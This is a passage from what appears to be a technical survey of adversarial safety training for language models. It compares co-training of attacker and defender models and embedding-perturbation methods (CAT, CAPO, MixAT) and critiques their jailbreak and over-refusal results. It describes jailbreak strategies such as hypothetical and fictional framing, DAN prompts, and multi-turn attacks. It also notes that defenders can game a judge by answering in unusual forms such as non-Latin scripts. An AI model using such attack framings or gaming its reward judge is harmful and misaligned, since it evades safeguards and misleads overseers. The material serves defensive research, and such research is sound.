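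A model can also learn something from the pairs that the developer did not intend. The Gemma model trained with BCT to stay calm under rejection became more willing to take on harmful personas when facts about them followed the question. Its alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. When the same facts came before the question, the score rose from 52.6 to 62.5. The training had apparently taught the model to cooperate with some kinds of added text and resist others, so a defence needs testing with the wrapper in several positions, including ones absent from training.

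## Training against a model that writes the attacks

The defences described so far train on a fixed set of attack prompts, and a defender can learn to resist that set and little else. In co-training, an attacker model keeps writing new prompts, and both models learn in the same process. One round has four steps:

1. The attacker takes a request from a dataset and writes several new versions of it.
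2. The defender answers each version, or computes how probable a stored harmful answer would be after it.
3. A judge, or a score based on those probabilities, picks the versions that worked best.
4. The attacker trains to write more prompts like these, and the defender trains to answer them well.

The next round starts from the two updated models. The aim is a defender that does well even on the worst version of each request:

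$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\,\tilde{x},y_w,y_l)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of possible rewordings of request $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the defender's loss. No attacker can try every rewording, so the best of a few samples stands in for the maximum. The defender learns only about the weaknesses that the attacker happens to find.

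In 2023, Ge and colleagues built an early version of the loop, MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), which uses SFT to update both models. The attacker imitates its own successful prompts, the defender imitates safe answers to them, and reward models select the examples. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) also fine-tunes on selected successes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes that procedure as freezing one model while training the other, and retraining the defender from scratch in each of two iterations. Loops of this kind discard failed attacks, but preference optimisation can use them because it trains on the contrast between an attack that worked and one that did not.

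### Adversarial Preference Learning

Wang and colleagues use DPO for both models. They avoid reward models for selecting attacks, since training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, and take the attack score from the defender's own probabilities:

$$S(\tilde{x}) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid \tilde{x})}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid \tilde{x})} - \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid \tilde{x})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid \tilde{x})}.$$

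The first term is high when the rewording $\tilde{x}$ makes the defender favour the dispreferred answer. The second subtracts a share $\alpha$ of the same quantity for the reference model. Suppose the log ratio is −40 for the defender and −60 for the reference model under one rewording, and −35 for both under another. With $\alpha = 0$, the second rewording scores higher (−35 against −40). With $\alpha = 1$, the first scores higher (20 against 0), because the defender has become weaker than the reference model on that rewording. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the two tie at −28.

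At $\alpha = 1$ the score equals $-\Delta$, the negative of the gap inside the DPO loss, so the highest-scoring rewording also has the highest loss. This matches the min-max objective exactly, but the defender starts as a copy of the reference model, so every rewording initially scores zero and the attacker gets no training signal.

Each iteration takes 1,024 requests from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data. The attacker, which starts as another copy of the same model, writes eight versions of each request. Call the version with the highest score $\tilde{x}^{+}$ and the one with the lowest $\tilde{x}^{-}$. If the arguments of the DPO loss are the prompt, the preferred text and the dispreferred text, the two updates minimise

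$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x;\,\tilde{x}^{+},\tilde{x}^{-}) \;\text{ for the attacker}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\tilde{x}^{+};\,y_w,y_l) \;\text{ for the defender}.$$

Both models take eight optimisation steps, and the loop runs for 30 iterations, or about eight hours on a few GPUs.

The defender does not generate any text during training, so the loop takes little compute, but the score measures only the probability of one stored harmful answer. A rewording could elicit a different harmful answer and still score low. The attacker is also instructed to write a more harmful version of the request, and no judge checks that the meaning stays the same, so the stored answers may not always fit the new prompt.

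The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. In the few-shot attack, another model is given examples of successful attacks and rewrites the request. The win rate is the share of 60 prompts on which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer more harmless than the original model's.

| Training | ASR, plain requests | ASR, few-shot | ASR, GCG | Harmlessness win rate | MT-Bench | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
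| None | 56.25% | 43.75% | 67.50% | 50.00% | 6.78 | 20.00% |
| DPO | 32.50% | 33.75% | 58.75% | 71.67% | 6.85 | 29.33% |
| Loop with an untrained attacker | 31.25% | 37.50% | 55.00% | 80.00% | 6.53 | 31.56% |
| Loop with a reward model as the score | 22.50% | 22.50% | 48.75% | 76.67% | 6.88 | 38.44% |
| Adversarial Preference Learning | 11.25% | 23.75% | 41.25% | 83.33% | 6.59 | 40.89% |

The win rate is weak evidence for the full method. Its lead over DPO is seven prompts, and its lead over the loop with an untrained attacker is two. The DPO baseline also used $\beta = 0.1$, while the full method used 0.01 for the defender, and Wang and colleagues' own tests show that a lower $\beta$ for the defender consistently raised the win rate. (CAPO, a baseline that perturbs word embeddings instead of rewording prompts, reached 70.00 per cent.)

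The choice of $\alpha$ looks unreliable for the same reason. The win rate was 83.33 per cent at $\alpha = 0.2$, but 71.67 per cent at both 0.1 and 0.4, and 75.00 per cent at zero. With only 60 prompts, this isolated peak may well be due to chance. The lowest win rate, 65.00 per cent at $\alpha = 1$, is at least consistent with the problem of identical starting scores.

The attack success rates are better evidence for training the attacker. The figures for plain requests appear to come from a set of 80, of which 25 succeeded after the loop with an untrained attacker and nine after the full method. For GCG the numbers were 44 and 33. Llama-3-8B had less to gain because it was already fairly safe. Its attack success rate fell from 7.50 to 6.25 per cent on plain requests and from 16.25 to 13.75 per cent on GCG, but the drop on the few-shot attack was larger, from 17.50 to 6.25 per cent.

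The model's MT-Bench score, a measure of helpfulness, fell slightly from 6.78 to 6.59. In a separate comparison of general answers, GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original 46.52 per cent of the time, which also suggests a slight loss. But the paper reports both 45.15 and 54.88 per cent on this comparison for what appears to be the same setting with an untrained attacker, so differences of a few points mean little.

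The refusal rate in the XSTest column roughly doubled, but the percentages don show how much of the increase was over-refusal caused by the loop. The paper lists more false refusals as a limitation. However, as in Zhao and colleagues' DOOR experiment, it is unclear which prompts were counted. Wang and colleagues describe using 250 harmless prompts, but the rates don't all give whole numbers of refusals out of 250. They do out of the full 450. If the team used the full set, refusals rose from 90 to 184, and most of the additional refusals could be correct refusals of harmful prompts.

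### Why AdvGame is not a zero-sum game

Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues, 2025) co-trains an attacker and a defender in a zero-sum game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses, and uses a single model for both roles. Paulus and colleagues object to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model that can write good attacks can also produce harmful text when prompted to, so it makes a poor defender. They also argue that if the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is much easier than finding a real jailbreak and teaches the defender little.

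Their system, AdvGame, uses two separate models and gives them goals that conflict without being exact opposites. A judge model compares texts in pairs, and its preference depends on whether the original request was harmful:

| Original request | Answer that counts as better for the defender | Answer that counts as better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | The better deflection | The more compliant answer |
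| Harmless | The more compliant answer | The better deflection |

A deflection here is a safe reply that offers related information instead of what the user asked for. Gibberish counts as neither deflection nor compliance, so the attacker gains nothing from it. The attacker also has an incentive to disguise harmless requests as harmful ones, which the defender must answer helpfully, so the same loop trains against both jailbreaks and over-refusal.

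Both models learn from preferences generated during training. For each request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, which gives the defender two preference pairs. It then compares the two versions, each shown with its better answer, which gives the attacker one pair. The defender's worse answer to an attack therefore doesn't affect how that attack is ranked. Both models then take a DPO step.

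A separate check determines whether each version kept the meaning of the original request. An unfaithful version always ranks below a faithful one, so the attacker cannot win by changing the subject. The defender receives only the reworded prompt, not the original or its label, and must decide from that whether to help.

AdvGame trains on answers sampled from the current defender, whereas Adversarial Preference Learning uses stored answers. Once the defender refuses reliably, most pairs for harmful requests will consist of two deflections, the kind of pair that weakened refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. AdvGame has no SFT term to counteract this, but sampling new answers probably provides a safeguard that a stored dataset lacks. If probability moved from refusals to compliance, compliant answers would appear among the new samples, and the judge would rank them below the deflections.

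Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, for up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs. Llama refused to write attacks, so the attacker in that experiment was a version of Llama with its refusals removed. In the table, DAN is a collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts, and the last two columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered.

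| Model | Training | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| | AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 29.7% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
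| | Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 9.8% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| | AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 2.1% | 69.9% | 88.0% |

AdvGame eliminated most successful attacks on Qwen, and both Qwen and Llama kept their general ability. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original for both models. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge compares open-ended answers, Qwen rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama from 33.6 to 41.0.

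Llama's loss of compliance was not slight, although the paper describes it that way. The trained model refused three in ten harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with about one in a hundred before training, but it answered more XSTest prompts than before. Only the WildJailbreak prompts imitate jailbreaks, so Llama seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts in that style. It also remained nearly as vulnerable to the DAN prompts as before. Training against disguised harmless requests was evidently not enough to prevent either problem in Llama.

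### Which parts of the loop matter

Tests on Qwen in which Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time produced a surprising ranking:

| Version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
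| Latest models write the training texts | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker to find jailbreaks made almost no difference to the attack success rate on HarmBench, but halved it on WildJailbreak. Much of the protection must come from showing the defender new rewordings and comparing the new answers it generates, even when the attacker does not improve. The trained attacker mattered more in Wang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their defender trained on stored answers, so only the prompts were new.

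The largest effect came from changing which parameters generate the training data. In the standard version, a moving average of each model's recent parameters generates the prompts and answers, and the newest parameters only learn from them. When the newest parameters generated the text instead, ASR on WildJailbreak rose to 49.5 per cent. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, a model overfits to its latest changes, which the average smooths out. A version with the IPO loss in place of DPO performed about as well as the standard one, so the exact preference loss seems to matter less than the judge or the source of the text.

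### Rewards for safety and helpfulness

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that needs numerical scores instead of pairs. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a judge gives each a reward $r_i$, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all the rewards are equal, the group teaches the model nothing.

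When Paulus and colleagues used GRPO in AdvGame, training was unstable and the results were worse, with ASRs of 14.9 per cent on HarmBench, 22.3 on WildJailbreak and 31.7 on DAN. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, got stable training from a more elaborate version, AdvGRPO. They train the attacker alone first because, if both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, as deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Nearly all the defender's answers are then safe, so their rewards are almost equal and learning stalls. After the attacker's initial training, the two models take turns, training for ten steps each.

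For the defender's helpfulness, the main change is a separate reward on harmless requests:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \text{harm}(y) & \text{if the request is harmful and the attacker has reworded it,}\\ \text{help}(y) & \text{if the request is harmless.}\end{cases}$$

GPT-4.1 scores both quantities from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score depends on how well the answer fits what the user wanted and how detailed it is, so a vague answer scores low even if it isn't a refusal. But unlike in AdvGame, the attacker never disguises the harmless requests, so the defender sees them in their original wording.

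With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, the results depended on the size of the attacker:

| Training | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak answered | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

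The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender also refused harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak more often. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely changed in either case.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defenders answer 95.6 and 93.6 per cent of XSTest prompts, compared with 81.2 per cent for AdvGame's. But they took AdvGame's figure from its own paper, where the untrained Qwen model answered only 82.4 per cent, whereas the same model answered 95.6 per cent in their own tests. Each loop therefore changed compliance by two points or less, and the apparent advantage comes from how the two teams measured it. Attack success rates have the same problem, since the untrained model's rate on HarmBench is 18.8 per cent in one paper and 31.6 per cent in the other. After allowing for these different baselines, AdvGRPO still left Qwen with a larger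 share of its original weakness to WildJailbreak and DAN prompts than AdvGame did.

It is also unclear how much the helpfulness reward contributed. The team removed or shortened three other parts of the system, one at a time with three random seeds each, but none of these tests removed the helpfulness reward. Removing the attacker's head start raised average ASR on WildJailbreak from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16.9 across the seeds. The evidence that the head start helps therefore comes from few runs with very uneven results.

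### Attackers that repeat themselves

Training an attacker only on success rewards it for settling on whatever works. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attackers converged on a narrow set of framings. They suspect that this is why the defender remained weak against the DAN prompts, which look different. Two published techniques for keeping a model's word choices varied did not solve the problem. One stabilised the randomness of individual tokens but did not change the attacker's main strategy, since a model can phrase the same trick in many ways.

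Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to measure the narrowing. A sentence encoder turns each attack into a vector, and $d_b$ is the average cosine distance between the vectors of the attacks written for one harmful behaviour $b$. Attack Diversity Retention compares the attacker after $u$ updates with the untrained one:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

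A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as at the start, and 0.75 means a quarter of the variety has been lost.

In each round, GRPO updated the attacker twice, with attack success as the only reward, and DPO updated the defender, Phi-4-mini, once. The defender trained on up to 64 pairs in which a short refusal was preferred to the harmful answer an attack had just elicited. It also trained on up to 32 benign retention pairs, in which the original model's answer to a harmless request was preferred to a refusal. The retention pairs serve the same purpose in DPO as retain data in SFT.

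After 12 rounds, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. In two of them, the attacks first became more varied, with retention reaching 1.41 and 1.66, before the attackers settled into a pattern. Over the 12 rounds, the attackers' first attempts against the original defender went from succeeding on at most 4 per cent of the 26 test behaviours to succeeding on 58 to 85 per cent.

The pattern was mostly hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. Its share of successful attacks, as labelled by an automatic classifier, rose from 14.4 per cent in the first three sets of training attacks to 63.2 per cent in the last three. The results varied between runs. Hypothetical framing made up 79 per cent of the final successes in one run, while another ended with four strategies that each accounted for 17 to 32 per cent. Wang and colleagues had seen something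 similar in a few examples from their training loop, where the attacker trained on a reward model's scores kept turning requests into questions about a villain in a story.

Part of the measured decline comes from longer attacks, since long texts tend to have more similar vectors. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was 0.68 to 0.72, with uncertainty intervals extending above 0.75. He also decided to stop at round 12 after seeing favourable intermediate results, so the intervals are somewhat optimistic, but a loss of roughly three tenths is still a clear narrowing.

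The experiment cannot show that co-training caused the attacker to narrow its range of attacks, because there was no comparison run with a frozen defender. An attacker trained only on success might narrow just as much, or more, against a target that never changes. A defender that learns to block the attacker's most common trick should in principle push it towards a new one. Here the defender was hardly strong enough to do that. The median share of training attacks that succeeded against the current defender rose from 4.2 per cent early in training to 40.1 per cent at the end.

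This also weakens the evidence that the benign retention pairs prevent over-refusal. At every check, the defender refused at most two more of 56 harmless prompts than it had before training. That is a good result, but small doses of DPO had not made the defender very resistant, and the experiment included no run without the retention pairs.

### Populations of attackers and defenders

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) try to keep the attacks varied by training four attackers alongside four defenders, each a small set of added parameters on one shared base model. Every 50 rounds, the method replaces the weakest member of a group with a modified copy of a stronger one or a mixture of two. A member counts as weak if it loses often or resembles the others too closely.

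The reinforcement-learning signal compares members of the same group that faced the same task and the same opponents:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq i} R_k,$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of member $i$ and $m$ is the number of members compared, usually two. If a prompt is easy for every attacker, all of them earn a high reward and none gets much credit for it.

Most of the paper concerns security flaws in program code. In its jailbreak experiment, the defender is a guard, a classifier that decides whether a request may reach a separate model. That model, Qwen3.5-9B, never changes. This is a system-level defence, so its results do not carry over directly to models that learn to refuse.

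| Guard | ASR, WildGuard as judge | ASR, Llama Guard 3 as judge | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| Trained with SFT | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one defender | 8.2% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Populations, ordinary credit | 5.9% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Populations, credit relative to peers | 4.6% | 5.3% | 3.8% |

Co-training a single pair improved only a little on SFT, while populations cut the remaining attacks by a third to a half, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The drop from 5.9 to 4.6 per cent is less certain, with a p-value of 0.041 over 12 seeds. The paper attributes part of populations' advantage to diversity, but its direct evidence comes from the code experiments, where removing the measures that maintain diversity reduced the number of concealment techniques in use and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

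### Who judges the defender

When a judge sets the rewards in a training loop, its mistakes also shape what the models learn. If the judge misses harmful answers in some unusual form, the defender can get the full reward by answering in that form. Bullwinkel and colleagues guarded against one case of this by setting the reward to zero when the defender replies to an English request largely in a non-Latin script. A test that used the same judge would miss the same harmful answers and rate the defender as safe.

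When AdvGame's judge scored answers one at a time, the scores on validation prompts looked better than in the standard version, but the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench was three times as high. The validation scores could not be compared between the two runs because they came from different judging methods.

Pahwa and colleagues therefore grade the results with WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, rather than with the classifier from HarmBench's validation set that supplied the rewards. The two graders rank the guards in the same order. Llama Guard 3 is the more independent of the two because it shares neither the reward classifier nor the supervised training data with the guards under test.

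The loops differ in how well they separate the two roles:

| Loop | Source of the training signal | Judge of the defender or attacker in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The defender's own probabilities | HarmBench's classifier, GPT-4o and Llama Guard |
| Paulus and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o for the fixed prompts |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | The recommended classifier for each benchmark |
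| Tava | HarmBench's classifier | HarmBench's classifier |
| Pahwa and colleagues | HarmBench's validation classifier | WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 |

In Tava's experiment, the attackers' success may therefore have risen partly because they got better at producing answers that this one classifier labels harmful. The same tendency in the classifier could also have favoured hypothetical framing. The tests used to measure diversity do not depend on the classifier, but the attackers being measured had trained on its rewards.

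### Attacks from outside the loop

Paulus and colleagues also ran three attacks from outside the training loop directly on the trained models: PAIR, TAP and GCG. TAP is a relative of PAIR that searches a branching tree of rewordings. For comparison, they tried ten prompts per request from AdvGame's attacker.

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
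| | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame's defence carried over well to PAIR and TAP, which weren't used in training but produce readable rewordings much like its attacker's. It carried over less well to GCG's gibberish suffixes, which still succeeded a quarter of the time and against which it did no better than Self-RedTeam on Qwen. Adversarial Preference Learning is also weaker against GCG, with an ASR of 41.25 per cent compared with 11.25 per cent for plain requests. AdvGRPO, and AdvGame on Llama, were weak against DAN prompts, which shows that even readable attacks can be too different from those the attacker wrote in training for the defence to carry over well.

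Long conversations are another gap. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers that adapt over up to five turns. The largest obtained harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 91.0 per cent of HarmBench requests, compared with 79.5 per cent in a single turn. But the defenders in their results learned only from single-turn attackers.

PAIR and TAP respond to each answer they receive, but they predate these defences, and Paulus and colleagues ran them with default settings. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers can defeat many published defences by adapting to each one. AdvGame's attacker adapted, but only to a defender that was also adapting. A harder test would freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving, as Shah and colleagues did with consistency training.

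## Training against perturbed word embeddings

Co-training loops need new attack text at every step, which takes a lot of computing to produce. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids this by shifting the embeddings of the prompt's words (the vectors that represent them inside the model) instead of changing the words themselves.

Searching over tokens is slow because a program can only swap one token for another and check the effect. It can change embeddings by any small amount, and a single gradient computation gives the direction to move each number in the prompt's embeddings to make a harmful answer more likely.

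R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *HarmBench*, trains a model against GCG suffixes and uses 2,570 passes through the model for each attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) cut this to 20 by attacking the embeddings. They calculate that a full R2D2 run takes about 166 million passes, while their methods, CAT and CAPO, take about 234,000 and 553,000. These counts don't account for GPUs processing many passes in parallel. *MixAT* (2025), which extends CAT, estimates that R2D2 takes 128 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and CAT about 13, so in practice CAT reduces GPU time about tenfold.

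### The inner and outer steps

The training problem has the same min-max form as in co-training, with a small shift $\delta$ in place of a rewording:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, \mathbf{e}(x)+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{e}(x)$ stands for the embeddings of prompt $x$ and $\delta_i$ is the shift applied to the $i$-th token's vector. The inner step finds the most damaging shift of length at most $\epsilon$, and the outer step trains the model to do well despite it.

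For jailbreaks, Xhonneux and colleagues give the inner step a narrower goal, which is to make one stored harmful answer $y_l$ as likely as possible:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\, \log \pi_\theta\big(y_l \mid \mathbf{e}(x)+\delta\big).$$

The search takes ten steps, and each step moves every number in the shift up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of its gradient. For the 7-billion-parameter models, $\epsilon$ was between 5 and 7.5 per cent of the average length of an embedding. After the search, one training step updates the model's parameters with $\delta^*$ held fixed. The next training step uses a new shift, found by searching against the updated model.

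### CAT and its utility data

CAT (continuous adversarial training) combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid \mathbf{e}(x)+\delta^*) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid \mathbf{e}(x)+\delta^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term is SFT on the refusal, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Both use the perturbed prompt. The third term is SFT on ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, and serves the same purpose as the retain data in DOOR. The training data contain seven of these conversations for every harmful request.

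Without the third term, the model could achieve a nearly perfect loss by refusing everything, because every remaining prompt is harmful and the preferred answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The second term increases this risk because it has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it long after the harmful answer's probability has become negligible. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and the affected models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switch off each of the first two terms once it passes a set threshold.

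### CAPO and its reference model

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) uses no utility data. It applies identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO by Azar and colleagues, to the perturbed prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big], \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid \mathbf{e}(x)+\delta^*)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid \mathbf{e}(x)+\delta^*)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

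(The paper prints a minus sign in front, which would reverse the training and is apparently left over from DPO.) DPO always rewards a wider gap, whereas IPO sets a target for it. At $\beta = 0.25$ the target is 2, so a gap of 10 is penalised as much as a gap of −6.

The reference model reads the plain prompt, so the gap $h$ does not start at zero. If the shift raises the harmful answer's log probability by 20 and lowers the refusal's by 5, $h$ starts at −25. Training then has to make the model prefer the refusal under attack as strongly as it originally did on the plain prompt, and increase that preference by 2. When Xhonneux and colleagues also perturbed the reference model's prompt, training became unstable.

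They argue that the reference model prevents collapse because the loss implicitly penalises drift from the original model. Unlike CAT's second term, CAPO's loss also stops rewarding change once the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer reaches its target. But the loss contains no harmless prompts, so it restrains the model's answers to them only indirectly. Like DPO, it constrains only the gap between the two answers. The experiments do not report the refusal's own probability, so they cannot rule out likelihood displacement.

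### First results

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column shows the share of 40 simple requests the model answered, such as a request for a story.

| Model | Training | ASR, GCG | ASR, AutoDAN | ASR, PAIR | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 69.4% | 97.5% |
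| | CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 67.3% | 65.0% |
| | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2B | None | 70.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 100.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 75.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 100.0% |
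| | CAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 56.7% | 99.0% |

The paper's results table labels the last row CAPO, but its text and settings describe CAPO runs only for Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2B. A fifth model, Llama-2-7B, already resisted PAIR, and CAT cut GCG's success rate against it from 42.5 to 5.0 per cent.

On Phi-3-mini, CAPO was both safer than CAT and more willing to answer harmless requests, which supports using the reference model. The paper reports that the CAPO-trained Phi-3-mini was completely robust to every attack, but an attack that put 64 examples of compliance before the request still succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time. The MMLU scores also understate the loss of helpfulness. On MT-Bench, which tests open conversation, CAPO lowered Gemma-2B's score from 5.76 to 4.58 out of 10 and Zephyr's from 7.28 to 5.51.

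The perturbations account for the gains. The same IPO training without them changed GCG's success by only one request on each of the two models. A single large step in the inner search worked about as well as ten small ones, reducing GCG's success against Gemma-2B by 62.5 points, so the method could need even less compute.

### From vectors to real prompts

Training a model to resist small shifts in its word embeddings would not obviously stop jailbreaks. Most perturbed prompts correspond to no actual text, and the shifts preserve the number and order of the tokens, whereas a role-play prompt or a paraphrase changes both. Any protection against real jailbreak prompts must come from the shifts and the prompts having similar effects deeper in the network.

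Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. This is weaker support than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models, all of them versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. GCG is also the text attack most like the training attack, since both follow gradients towards a fixed harmful answer.

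*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers by Fu and colleagues that offer some theoretical support for training against perturbed embeddings, particularly as a defence against suffix attacks. One concludes that training against suffixes of a given length also protects against quadratically longer ones, though this result does not cover attacks that rewrite the whole request. The other uses a theory of in-context learning, the way models learn from examples in the prompt, to explain why perturbing embeddings helps against text-based attacks.

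*MixAT* tests transfer most thoroughly, retraining CAT on four models and running seven kinds of prompt against each, including plain requests. A request counts in the third column of figures if at least one of the seven kinds of prompt succeeded on it.

| Model | Training | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
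| | CAT | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| | MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 70.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| | MixAT | 5.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
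| | CAT | 12.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

CAT stopped most GCG suffixes but did little against PAIR, and on Llama-3-8B it did nothing. An attacker who could try every method would still have succeeded on at least two thirds of requests. Resistance to perturbed embeddings therefore carries over to GCG but poorly predicts resistance to rewritten prompts.

However, the result of a single PAIR run is unreliable. Xhonneux and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 10 per cent for their Zephyr model, but three runs of PAIR against the published version in the later study gave 42.5, 17.5 and 5.0 per cent. Even so, at least one attack worked on 40 to 70 per cent of requests in those runs, far more than for MixAT.

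### Adding real text

MixAT keeps CAT's three losses and changes the prompts. It begins with a paraphrase that uses one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. The set of possible attacks becomes

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\,\mathbf{e}(x')+\delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$. By default, half the batches use perturbed paraphrases and the other half use perturbed plain requests.

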